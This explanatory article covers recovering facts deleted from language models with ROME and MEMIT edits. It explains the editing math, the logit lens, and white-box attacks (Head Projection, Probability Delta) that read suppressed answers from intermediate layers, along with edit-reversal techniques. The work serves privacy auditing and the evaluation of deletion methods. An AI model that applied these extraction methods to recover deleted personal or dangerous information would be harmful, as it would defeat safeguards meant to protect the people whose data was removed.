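# Recovering Deleted Facts from a Language Model's Hidden States after ROME and MEMIT Edits

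## How a fact is deleted with ROME or MEMIT, and how hidden states can be read

Deleting a fact from a language model means changing the model's weights so that it stops giving one particular answer. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its weights are numbers set during training. The weights store many facts, including some that developers or private individuals would like to remove, such as a home address or a step in making a weapon. Retraining the model without the text that contains those facts takes a lot of computation. Model editing takes less because it changes only a small part of the weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact by updating a single weight matrix, and MEMIT extends the method to several matrices and thousands of facts. Both were designed to replace an old fact with a new one, and other researchers later used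 them to remove facts.

Editing seems to offer more than teaching a model to refuse, since a model that refuses may still hold the information, and anyone with a copy of the weights can look for it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, tested ROME and MEMIT as deletion tools on models with public weights, mainly GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The edited models largely stopped giving the answers, but in many cases the answers could still be read from the vectors the network computes on its way to an output. How this can happen depends on what the edit changes and how one turns an internal vector back into a word.

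### A factual prompt inside a transformer

An unedited GPT model continues the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". This example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME.

The model, a transformer, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). Each token occupies a position $i$ and starts out as a vector $h_i^{(0)}$ of $H$ numbers, 1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2. Every layer $l$ then adds two further vectors to it:

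$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The result $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. The vector $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from the layer's attention block, which combines hidden states from position $i$ and the positions before it. Attention is the only way for information to pass from one token to another, and it passes forwards only. The vector $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that works on each position separately:

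$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}^{(l)}\;\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}^{(l)}\,\gamma(\text{input})\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the input to a standard size, the matrix $W_{fc}$ expands it to a longer vector of $D$ numbers, $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and $W_{proj}$ brings the result back to length $H$. The input is the residual stream at that position, which is the running sum of attention and MLP updates that each block reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 this input already includes the layer's attention output, whereas GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel.

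After the last layer $L$ the model takes the hidden state at the last position $T$, normalises it once more with a final function $\gamma_f$, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. That gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\gamma_f\!\left(h_T^{(L)}\right)\right)$$

So the answer has some way to travel. The prompt names its subject near the beginning, and the prediction comes out at "of".

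Meng and colleagues looked for where the answer enters by running GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual prompts under three conditions. In the normal run, the model gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0%. When they added noise to the subject's initial vectors, the probability fell to about 8.5%. They then kept the noise but restored one hidden state at a time to its clean value. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Much of this effect came through the MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at that token over a window of ten layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They propose that middle-layer MLPs write information about the Space Needle into the residual stream at the end of "Needle", and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant part to the end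 of the prompt.

Newer models show the same two sites. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, applied ROME and MEMIT to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then swapped in hidden states from a second run on a longer prompt. Swaps at the last subject token changed the prediction mainly in the earlier layers, while swaps at the last token of the prompt changed it mainly in the later layers. However, tracing results are a poor guide to which layer to edit, because the strength of the tracing effect at a layer explains only a small part of how well an edit there works.

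### The MLP matrix as a store of key-value pairs

ROME treats $W_{proj}$ as a lookup table that maps keys to values. A key $k$ is the vector that enters the matrix, and a value $v = Wk$ is the vector that leaves it, where $W$ is $W_{proj}$ without its subscript and layer number. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention. At the last subject token, the key encodes the subject, such as "Space Needle", and the value carries properties of that subject, including its city. Unlike an ordinary table, the matrix has no separate rows for different pairs, because all the pairs share the same weights.

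Write all the keys that training stored as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the matching values as the columns of $V$. Suppose training found the $W$ that makes $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$ as small as possible. Then $W$ satisfies the standard equation for least squares:

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

Nobody can list the columns of $K$ and $V$ for a real model, and the assumption that training solved this exact problem is an idealisation. Neither problem matters much in practice, because the edit requires only the product $KK^\top$, which can be estimated.

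### ROME: choosing a key and a value, then changing the matrix

To make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the subject, "Space Needle", and a value $v_*$ that leads to the new answer $y^*$, "Paris".

The key is simply what the model already produces. One passes the subject's name through the network and records the vector entering $W_{proj}$ at the last subject token in the chosen layer $l^*$. Since that vector varies somewhat with the preceding text, ROME puts $N$ short random passages $c_j$ before the subject $s$ and averages:

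$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(c_j + s)$$

where $k(\cdot)$ stands for the recorded vector. Meng and colleagues give 50 passages in their main text and 20 in their implementation notes. The exact number seems not to matter: with 60 passages their overall editing score stayed at 89.2, and with none it dropped to 86.1.

The value takes more work. There is no existing vector for "the Space Needle, in Paris", so ROME searches for one by gradient descent. During the search the weights stay fixed. The procedure overwrites the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and looks at the probabilities that come out at the end. It adjusts $z$ to lower the loss

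$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log p_z\!\left(y^* \mid c_j + x\right) \;+\; \lambda_{KL}\, D_{KL}\!\left(p_z(\cdot \mid x') \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x')\right)$$

Here $x$ is the factual prompt, $p_z$ is the model's output distribution with $z$ in place, and $p$ is the output distribution of the untouched model. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second term uses another prompt, $x'$, of the form "The Space Needle is a". Its Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, weighted by $\lambda_{KL}$, measures how much the two distributions differ on that prompt, so it penalises a $z$ that changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops sooner if the loss reaches 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the new answer when the second term is negligible. The best $z$ becomes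 $v_*$.

Only now do the weights change. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as it can while mapping the new key exactly to the new value:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$ of length $H$, handles the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

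Subtracting the equation for the old $W$ removes $V$ altogether. With $C = KK^\top$, what remains is $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and since $C$ is symmetric,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Substituting the first formula into $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives the expression for $\Lambda$. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

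The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, a record of which directions in key space the model uses and how heavily. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys that they collect by running Wikipedia articles through the model. Multiplying $C$ by a constant leaves the ROME update unchanged, so the estimate need only be right up to scale. What $C$ does becomes clearer from the effect of the edit on some other key $k$:

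$$\hat W k - W k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Every other key receives some fraction of the shift meant for $k_*$. For example, suppose keys are two-dimensional and $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so keys use the first direction much more than the second. If $k_* = (1,1)$, the key $(1,0)$ gets one fifth of the shift and the key $(0,1)$ gets four fifths. The side effects are therefore larger in directions where, according to $C$, few keys lie. *CoRect* (2026) restates the problem as minimizing the average change to the outputs for ordinary keys while satisfying the constraint for $k_*$ exactly.

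*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a flaw in the original ROME code that is relevant to anyone repeating such experiments. The update formula mixed the averaged key with the key from the bare prompt. The corrected version, r-ROME, produces updates about ten times smaller in norm and made 5,000 successive edits without wrecking the model, whereas the original failed within 100. Patil and colleagues delete one fact at a time, so this breakdown does not arise in their main experiments.

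### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME's exact constraint causes problems as the number of edits grows. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) made 10,000 edits to GPT-J from zsRE, a set of short factual questions. When they applied the edits one after another with ROME, the model gave the intended answer in 21.0% of cases, compared with 96.7% with MEMIT.

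MEMIT drops the requirement that each new key map exactly to its value and puts the new pairs into the same least-squares sum as the old ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats this as the main difference between the two methods, which otherwise pursue the same goal of preserving old associations while storing new ones. Let $K_1$ and $M_1$ hold the new keys and values as columns. Let $R = M_1 - WK_1$ be the gap between the values one wants and the values the old matrix gives. Solving the enlarged least-squares problem and subtracting the equation for the old $W$, as before, yields the change to the matrix:

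$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[kk^\top\right]$$

The expectation is again an average over sampled keys. This time the scale matters, because $\lambda$ sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. A typical value of $\lambda$ is 15,000.

For a single fact with key $k$ and gap $r$ the formula simplifies to something close to ROME's:

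$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k)^\top}{1 + q}, \qquad q = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$$

ROME's update, written the same way, has only $q$ in the denominator. Because of the extra 1 in its denominator, MEMIT moves the output for $k$ only a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the way to its target. A single MEMIT update to one matrix is therefore always a little weaker than the ROME update toward the same target, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it even weaker.

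The other difference is the spread over layers. MEMIT takes a consecutive range of layers and calls the last of them $L$ (in this formula the last edited layer, no longer the last in the model). For each fact $i$ it finds by gradient descent a target $z_i$ for the whole hidden state at the last subject token after layer $L$, where ROME sought a target for one MLP's output. It then works upwards through the range. At layer $l$ it sets out to add

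$$r_i^{l} = \frac{z_i - h_i^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

to the value for fact $i$, applies the formula for $\Delta$, reruns the model to see how far $h_i^L$ has moved, and goes on to the next layer. Patil and colleagues edit layers 5 to 7 of GPT-J with MEMIT. Layer 5 then aims at a third of the distance, layer 6 at half of what is left, and layer 7 at all of the remainder, which comes to equal thirds if each update does its full share. With ROME they edit layer 6 only. (The MEMIT paper itself used a wider range for GPT-J, layers 3 to 8.) The two methods leave visibly different marks. In GPT-2 XL, according to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a ROME edit amplifies the signal at its one layer about 35-fold, while MEMIT makes smaller changes at each of several layers.

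### From replacing an answer to deleting it

ROME and MEMIT can each be used to delete a fact by changing only the loss that picks the new value ($v_*$ in ROME, $z_i$ in MEMIT), which is called the deletion objective. The key, the covariance and the closed-form update stay the same because they don't depend on what the new value is for. Patil and colleagues use three deletion objectives from earlier work as baselines. In the table, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the original answer, $d$ a fixed filler string, and $y^*$ a false answer.

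| Deletion objective | What the search for $v_*$ does | Effect on the Space Needle prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Erasure | minimises $p(y \mid x)$ | pushes down "Seattle" |
| Empty Response | maximises $p(d \mid x)$ | pushes up "dummy" or "I don't know" |
| Error Injection | maximises $p(y^* \mid x)$ | pushes up another city, such as "Paris" |

Fact Erasure is the most literal of these, but it doesn't specify what the model should output instead. Empty Response resembles training a chatbot to decline a question. Of the two filler strings, "dummy" worked better against extraction, so Patil and colleagues used it in their main experiments. Error Injection is ROME's original use under a different name. They include it to test how well new false information displaces the old, and note that no one would want a deployed model to answer sensitive questions incorrectly.

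Empty Response and Error Injection share a weakness, which is that neither formula contains $y$. If "dummy" reaches a probability of 99%, all other tokens together have only 1%, so "Seattle" becomes improbable, but its rank among those tokens can stay the same. "Seattle" may well be the second most probable token, and someone who could see the full list of probabilities would then not need access to the hidden states to find it. Fact Erasure at least acts on "Seattle" directly.

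### Reading a hidden state with the logit lens

A hidden state is a list of a few thousand unlabelled numbers, but it holds plenty of information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to vision-language models, asked whether a particular object was present, and trained simple linear classifiers on the hidden states. The classifiers recovered the colours, shapes and sizes of objects with near-perfect accuracy, including objects that the question had not mentioned. Such a classifier needs labelled training data for each property. Reading single words from a hidden state requires no extra training, because the model already contains a component that does this.

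This is the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace it to work on GPT-2 from 2020. One takes the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and treats it as though it were the last:

$$D^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\gamma_f\!\left(h_T^{(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

For each layer, $D^{(\ell)}$ is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and at $\ell = L$ it equals the model's real output. The formula includes the final normalisation $\gamma_f$, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies learned scales and offsets. Without it, the unembedding matrix would receive vectors on a scale it wasn't trained on. Descriptions of the method often mention only the multiplication by $W_U$, so this step is easy to miss when reimplementing the lens. One can read any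 position this way, but the last position of the prompt is the natural place to look for an answer, because the model predicts the next token from there.

That this works at all follows from the way layers add to the residual stream. Write $F_{\ell'}$ for everything that a later layer $\ell'$ adds. The final hidden state is then

$$h_T^{(L)} = h_T^{(\ell)} + \sum_{\ell'=\ell+1}^{L} F_{\ell'}$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of rebuilding it, so a model can keep much the same coordinates from layer to layer, and a direction that means "Seattle" to the unembedding matrix can mean something similar several layers earlier. In GPT-2 the reading often starts as nonsense or a shallow guess of the right part of speech, improves through the middle of the network,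 and settles on the final answer some way before the end.

A model's coordinates can change between layers, though, and where they do, the lens gives wrong readings. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the assumption as one coordinate system shared by all layers, which holds well near the output but often fails in earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues measured the drift in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance of hidden states across layers, and found that it grew with the number of layers between them. On a sample text, the lens gave no interpretable readings for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Even a plausible-looking reading can be biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's bias toward some tokens over others, relative to the final output, was 4 to 5 bits of divergence.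 By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a very large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

The logit lens works worst at early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that its top predictions there are mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent. That group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so the lens is probably returning something close to noise. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) examined models that handle text, images and sound together. In three of the models tested, the logit lens showed almost no signal at any layer, yet trained linear classifiers read the same information from the hidden states with 83 to 99% accuracy. Later lenses replace the missing layers with a trained map or an averaged derivative, and can read more from the hidden states.

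Another objection is that the lens may not show what causes the model's output. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a token the lens ranks first at layer 10 may vanish by the end, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a decoded token shows information that can be recovered from the state, which the model need not use in its own computation. This is a serious limitation for explaining how a model reasons, but it matters much less for deletion, because a person who extracts an address from layer 18 has the address whether or not the model would have used it. The errors that matter here are therefore mostly cases where the lens misses a deleted answer. An answer that shows up clearly is a leak, but a blank reading may only mean that the answer is written in coordinates the unembedding matrix does not share.

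### What the ordinary loss leaves unconstrained

In GPT-J, the ROME edit acts at layer 6, and more than twenty layers follow it. The search for $v_*$ sends a trial vector through all of them but scores only the final output distribution. For all three deletion objectives above, the loss depends only on $D^{(L)}$, not on the intermediate distributions $D^{(\ell)}$ with $\ell < L$ that the lens computes from hidden states. When Patil and colleagues adapted ROME to Llama-2-7B, they set the code to compute its loss from layer 31, the last of that model's 32 layers, counting from zero.

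Consider two candidate values for the Space Needle under Empty Response. With one, "Seattle" never becomes prominent at any layer. With the other, "Seattle" is the top token in the logit-lens distribution two thirds of the way through the layers, and the last few layers then push it below "dummy". The ordinary loss constrains only the final distribution, so if both values give "dummy" the same final probability, they have the same loss, and gradient descent may stop at either. ROME's second term does not distinguish them either, because it also compares final distributions, but on a different prompt. MEMIT adds a penalty that, according to *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), keeps the new target state close to the original one. If that penalty has any effect here, it favours leaving most of the old content in place and changing just enough to produce the right output.

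## Deciding what counts as a recovered fact

The ordinary loss does not constrain the intermediate layers, so only a test can show whether "Seattle" is still readable after an edit. Because an attack on the hidden states usually yields a list of tokens, the test needs a rule for what counts as finding the answer. Patil and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the answer $A$ to a question $Q$ and runs some procedure on the edited model to produce a candidate set $C$. The attack succeeds if $A$ is anywhere in $C$. The size of the set, $B$, is the attack's budget.

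### Why a list of candidates can be a leak

Patil and colleagues justify the rule with three scenarios. In "password attempts", the attacker doesn't know the answer but can check guesses, for example by trying to log in to someone's account. NIST, the US standards agency, tells services to disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failures and lets them set lower limits, so a service that follows these rules can allow an attacker to try a list of 20 guesses.

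In "parallel pursuit," the attacker does not need to check which candidate is correct. Someone who wants to harass a person and has ten possible email addresses can write to all ten.

In the last scenario, "verification by data owner", the attacker is the person who asked for the deletion, or a regulator. They already know the answer and want to check whether it can still be extracted from the model. If a person's work address keeps appearing in a short list of candidates, they have good reason to say it was not deleted. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which advises the EU's national privacy regulators, takes a similar view in its opinion on AI models. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data by reasonable means is insignificant, and the assessment should consider direct access to the model as well as queries. Regulators may demand tougher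 testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. The Board also warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test.

The EDPB's standard applies to "any data subject", which is stricter than requiring a low average recovery rate. If an attack recovers 2% of deleted addresses, the people whose addresses it recovers have no protection.

### The success rate at B = 1 and B = 20

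For $N$ deleted facts, with prompt $x_i$, original answer $y_i$ and candidate set $C_i$, the measure is the share of facts whose answer is in its set:

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[y_i \in C_i\right], \qquad |C_i| = B$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The answer's position within the set makes no difference. In practice $B$ is an upper limit, since an attack that gathers tokens from several layers often gathers the same token twice.

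Earlier work on extraction counted an answer as recovered only if it came out in a single guess ($B=1$). Patil and colleagues consider this definition of an attack too strict, given the scenarios above. After ROME edits to GPT-J with the Empty Response objective, their best attack recovered 18% of the answers at $B=1$ and roughly double that, 38%, at $B=20$. The success rates level off beyond 20 candidates.

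### What the attacker has

With white-box access, the attacker has the edited model's weights and architecture, and can run it and read its hidden states. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and receive randomly sampled outputs. Both cases assume that the attacker knows the question, which Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) call a relatively strong assumption in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. The assumption holds for data owners, who know what to ask about, but an outsider may not know which facts someone removed.

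The threat model also assumes that the attacker lacks the weights from before the edit. An attacker who had them could ask the original model the question, without using hidden states, and could also work out what to ask by comparing the two models. Multiplying ROME's change to the matrix by the key covariance gives $\Lambda k_*^\top$, as in the derivation of ROME, so every row of the product is a multiple of the edited subject's key. The attacker can therefore run a pool of candidate names through the original model and find the one whose key points in the same direction. Sun and colleagues extended this to MEMIT and other editors, and recovered over 99% of the edited subjects on Llama3-8B-Instruct when the true subject was in the pool. To find the relation, they looked for the prompt on which the edited model is much more certain than the original. This should work better for Empty Response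 and Error Injection than for Fact Erasure, which doesn't train the model to be certain of anything.

The experiments use GPT-J as a stand-in for a model whose original weights are private, although GPT-J's are public. The threat model fits a developer who edits a model before first publishing its weights, or a company that keeps its weights private but has the edited copy stolen. It does not cover a corrected version of a model that people have already downloaded.

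Keeping the originals private may not be enough either. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, undid ROME edits using only the edited weights. They wrote the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices (its singular value decomposition) and dropped the largest ones, where a strong rank-one edit tends to end up. On GPT-J, dropping one matrix restored the original next-token prediction in 32% of 310 cases, dropping two restored it in 73%, and dropping fourteen restored it in 80%. The best figure for GPT-2 XL was 94%. These edits replaced one answer with another, so the results may not hold for deletion objectives. Still, they suggest success rates from reading hidden states understate what someone with the weights can recover.

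### Measures reported beside attack success

An attack on a fact that the edit never suppressed says nothing about deletion, so one first needs to know that the edit worked on the final output. The rewrite score measures this. Let $M$ be the original model and $M^*$ the edited one. For objectives that raise the probability of a target $t$ ("dummy" under Empty Response, the false answer under Error Injection), it is the achieved share of the possible increase:

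$$\frac{p(t \mid x; M^*) - p(t \mid x; M)}{1 - p(t \mid x; M)}$$

For Fact Erasure and other objectives that lower the probability of the original answer $y$, it is the share of that probability which has gone:

$$1 - \frac{p(y \mid x; M^*)}{p(y \mid x; M)}$$

Both formulas equal 1 for a perfect edit and 0 for no change, and Patil and colleagues report them as percentages. If the probability of "Seattle" falls from 50% to 0.5%, the second formula gives 99%. Only the second tracks "Seattle" itself, so the two are not interchangeable. Both use only the last layer.

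The other measures concern damage. Deleting everything a model knows would bring attack success to zero, so the actual aim is to find an edited model that minimises

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B(M^*) + \lambda\,\text{Damage}(M^*, M)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is how much lost knowledge one would accept for a given gain in secrecy. It differs between a home address and a step in making a weapon, and Patil and colleagues don't try to set it. They report success and damage separately, and they measure damage in two ways. Random damage is the change in accuracy on 100 other facts, which they draw from the same dataset after each edit. Neighbourhood damage is the change in accuracy on facts that share the deleted fact's relation and answer, such as the location of another Seattle landmark. They count an output as correct if it contains the true answer.

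Neighbourhood damage is the more sensitive of the two measures because, as Meng and colleagues observed, an edit is most likely to affect related subjects, whereas unrelated prompts come from a very large space of facts. This study has no neighbourhood prompts for zsRE, so low damage figures on that dataset are weak evidence that the edits were harmless.

A low attack success rate can mislead on its own. Besides ROME and MEMIT, Patil and colleagues tried constrained fine-tuning, which uses ordinary gradient steps to train the matrix that ROME edits and caps how far any single weight may move. With an objective that covers rephrased prompts, it cut the success of their black-box attack on GPT-J to 13%, lower than any ROME or MEMIT edit achieved on the same dataset. But it also changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27 points, so the model had apparently become worse at giving that answer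 to any question.

### The facts in the sample

The test facts come from two public datasets, CounterFact and zsRE. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records, each with a prompt, a true answer, a false answer, and neighbouring prompts. The zsRE questions come from Wikipedia. These facts aren't sensitive, but they are useful for testing because a program can check whether a one-word answer is in a candidate set. That would be much harder for a description of a dangerous procedure.

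Patil and colleagues keep only records that meet three conditions. The answer must be a single token. The model's generated text must contain the answer, which counts as knowing the fact. GPT-J meets this condition for 34% of single-token CounterFact prompts and 25% of single-token zsRE prompts. Finally, the original model must give the answer a probability of at least 0.02, since a drop from a near-zero probability would be hard to interpret. They draw 587 CounterFact facts and 454 zsRE facts from those that pass, and tune the attacks on a separate set of 100.

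With samples of this size, small differences in success rate could easily be due to chance. If the facts were independent draws, a success rate $p$ would have a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The 38% on CounterFact (221 of 587 facts) would then have a 95% interval of about 34% to 42%. The same rate on zsRE would have a margin of 4.5 points either way. Two rates near 38% from separate CounterFact samples would have to differ by about 5.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A rate of 2.4% (14 of 587 facts) would have an interval of roughly 1.4% to 4%.

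The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many facts share a relation or an answer and so are not independent. But when two objectives are tested on the same facts, comparing them fact by fact can detect smaller differences than comparing these intervals can.

### The ceiling: attacking a model that nobody has edited

How much a 38% success rate says about an edit depends on whether the same attack finds 40% of answers in the unedited model or all of them. The study has no row for the unedited model, but the constrained fine-tuning results contain a good substitute. Of the attacks below, Head Projection and Probability Delta take their candidates from logit-lens readings, and Input Rephrasing samples answers to reworded prompts. All figures are percentages or percentage points, for GPT-J on CounterFact at $B=20$.

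| Objective under constrained fine-tuning | Head Projection attack | Probability Delta attack | Input Rephrasing attack | Random damage | Neighbourhood damage | Rewrite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Erasure | 47.53 | 93.02 | 29.09 | 4.27 | 27.02 | 95.89 |
| Empty Response | 78.94 | 80.70 | 61.69 | 0.70 | 5.57 | 97.51 |
| Input Rephrasing defence | 46.85 | 58.77 | 13.12 | 4.25 | 26.95 | 95.90 |
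| Head Projection defence | 99.15 | 96.76 | 75.81 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Max-Entropy defence | 99.32 | 96.93 | 75.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(The published results also include Error Injection, but four of its six numbers are identical to those for Llama-2-7B, which looks like a copying error.)

The last two objectives should have removed the answer from the intermediate layers, but with this training method the rewrite score and the damage are both at or near zero, so these models are effectively unedited. Patil and colleagues don't explain why the training failed, but the results show how well the attacks work when the fact is fully present. Head Projection finds it about 99% of the time, Probability Delta 97%, and Input Rephrasing only 76%.

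Relative to what each attack can do on an intact model, ROME with Empty Response protected about equally well against all three. The attacks' success rates are 36.8%, 37.7% and 29.0%, with the black-box attack lowest, but as shares of their own ceilings they are 37%, 39% and 38%.

The Fact Erasure row also shows that an answer can often be recovered despite a high rewrite score. Fine-tuning removed 96% of the answer's final probability, but Probability Delta still found the answer in 93% of cases.

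### The floor: a model that never knew the fact

Some attacks would succeed even if deletion were perfect. A model with no information about the Space Needle can still infer from the prompt that the answer is a city, and "Seattle" is a reasonable guess. The 2023 study doesn't measure this floor, which is the success rate of the same attack on such a model.

Simple arithmetic shows that it could matter. In CounterFact the average relation has 645 records but only 60 distinct answers. Suppose that all 60 are equally common and that a guesser, without touching the model, writes down 20 of them. The true answer will be on the list a third of the time. In general, with $m$ equally common answers the hit rate is $B/m$, up to a maximum of 1:

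| Possible answers | Hit rate at B = 1 | Hit rate at B = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (the continents) | 14% | 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 60 (average CounterFact relation) | 1.7% | 33% |
| 749 (all answers in CounterFact) | 0.1% | 2.7% |

If some answers are more common than others, a guesser does even better by listing those first. The single-token filter also shortens the list of possible answers.

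A third is uncomfortably close to 38%, but the logit-lens attacks guess inefficiently. Their lists repeat tokens across layers and include words like "the", so their success rate by chance alone is probably well below a third, though nobody has measured how far below. The 18% at $B=1$ is better evidence that facts survive the edit, since it is about ten times the chance rate for an average relation. A budget of one may be too strict as a standard of security, but an attack is much less likely to succeed by luck with only one guess. A lucky list is as useful to the password attacker as any other, but no deletion method could prevent lucky guesses.

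Where researchers have measured a floor, it was high. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled $k$ answers per question and scored the most revealing one, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They could retrain a small Llama model without the facts in question. This model scored 0.169 with one sample, 0.447 with 16 and 0.508 with 32, while the model that had learned the facts scored 0.288, 0.723 and 0.791. At 16 samples, then, more than half of the original model's score needed no knowledge of the facts. With both reference points one can rescale a raw score $s$:

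$$\frac{s - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

NPO, an unlearning method in the same comparison, scored 0.558 at 16 samples. That is 77% of the original model's score, but after rescaling only 40% of the gap remains. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) applies the same kind of rescaling to readings of hidden states.

Retraining GPT-J without each deleted fact would take far too much compute. A simpler substitute is to measure how often each candidate set contains the answer to a different fact, chosen at random from the same relation. If the sets for Seattle landmarks contain "Chicago" as often as "Seattle", the attack has shown only that the answer is a city. This control still somewhat underestimates how often a model that never learned the fact would produce the right answer, because such a model can guess from the subject's name. For example, a French-sounding name suggests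 that someone's native language is French.

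## Reading the deleted answer from intermediate layers

An attacker can build a candidate set from hidden states by running the edited model on the prompt only once. They keep the hidden state at the last position after every layer and apply the logit lens to each. For GPT-J, this gives 28 distributions over roughly 50,000 tokens, from which the attacker may pick 20 tokens. Patil and colleagues often saw the deleted answer appear among the most probable tokens at some intermediate layers of an edited model and disappear by the last layer, and they proposed two rules for picking tokens based on this pattern.

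### Two rules for picking candidates

The Head Projection attack takes the most probable tokens. The attacker chooses a set of layers $L$ (from here on a set, no longer the number of the last layer) and a number $k$, lists the $k$ most probable tokens at each chosen layer, and merges the lists:

$$C_{\text{HP}} = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \text{top-}k\!\left(D^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad B = k\,|L|$$

Here $D^{(\ell)}$ is the logit-lens distribution after layer $\ell$, and $|L|$ is the number of layers in the set.

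The Probability Delta attack takes the tokens whose probability changes most between one layer and the next:

$$C_{\text{PD}} = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \left[\text{top-}k\!\left(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\right) \cup \text{bottom-}k\!\left(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\right)\right]$$

The top-$k$ entries of the difference are the largest rises, and the bottom-$k$ entries are the largest falls. An answer that becomes prominent halfway through the network and then vanishes can get onto the list either when it rises or when it falls. Using both sets of entries gives up to $2k|L|$ candidates. To stay within a fixed budget, the attacker can halve $k$, keep only the rises, or keep only the falls.

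The changes are differences in probability, not ratios. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a hundred times more probable, but it ranks below one that rises from 0.30 to 0.32.

### An example with invented numbers

Patil and colleagues illustrate the attacks with the prompt "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of", for which the deleted answer is "Spain". Suppose an Empty Response edit has changed a six-layer model's output to "dummy". The probabilities below are invented.

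| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Madrid | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| **Spain** | 0.01 | 0.06 | **0.30** | **0.28** | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| dummy | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| all other tokens together | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

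Thousands of tokens share the last row, so none of them gets onto any of the lists below.

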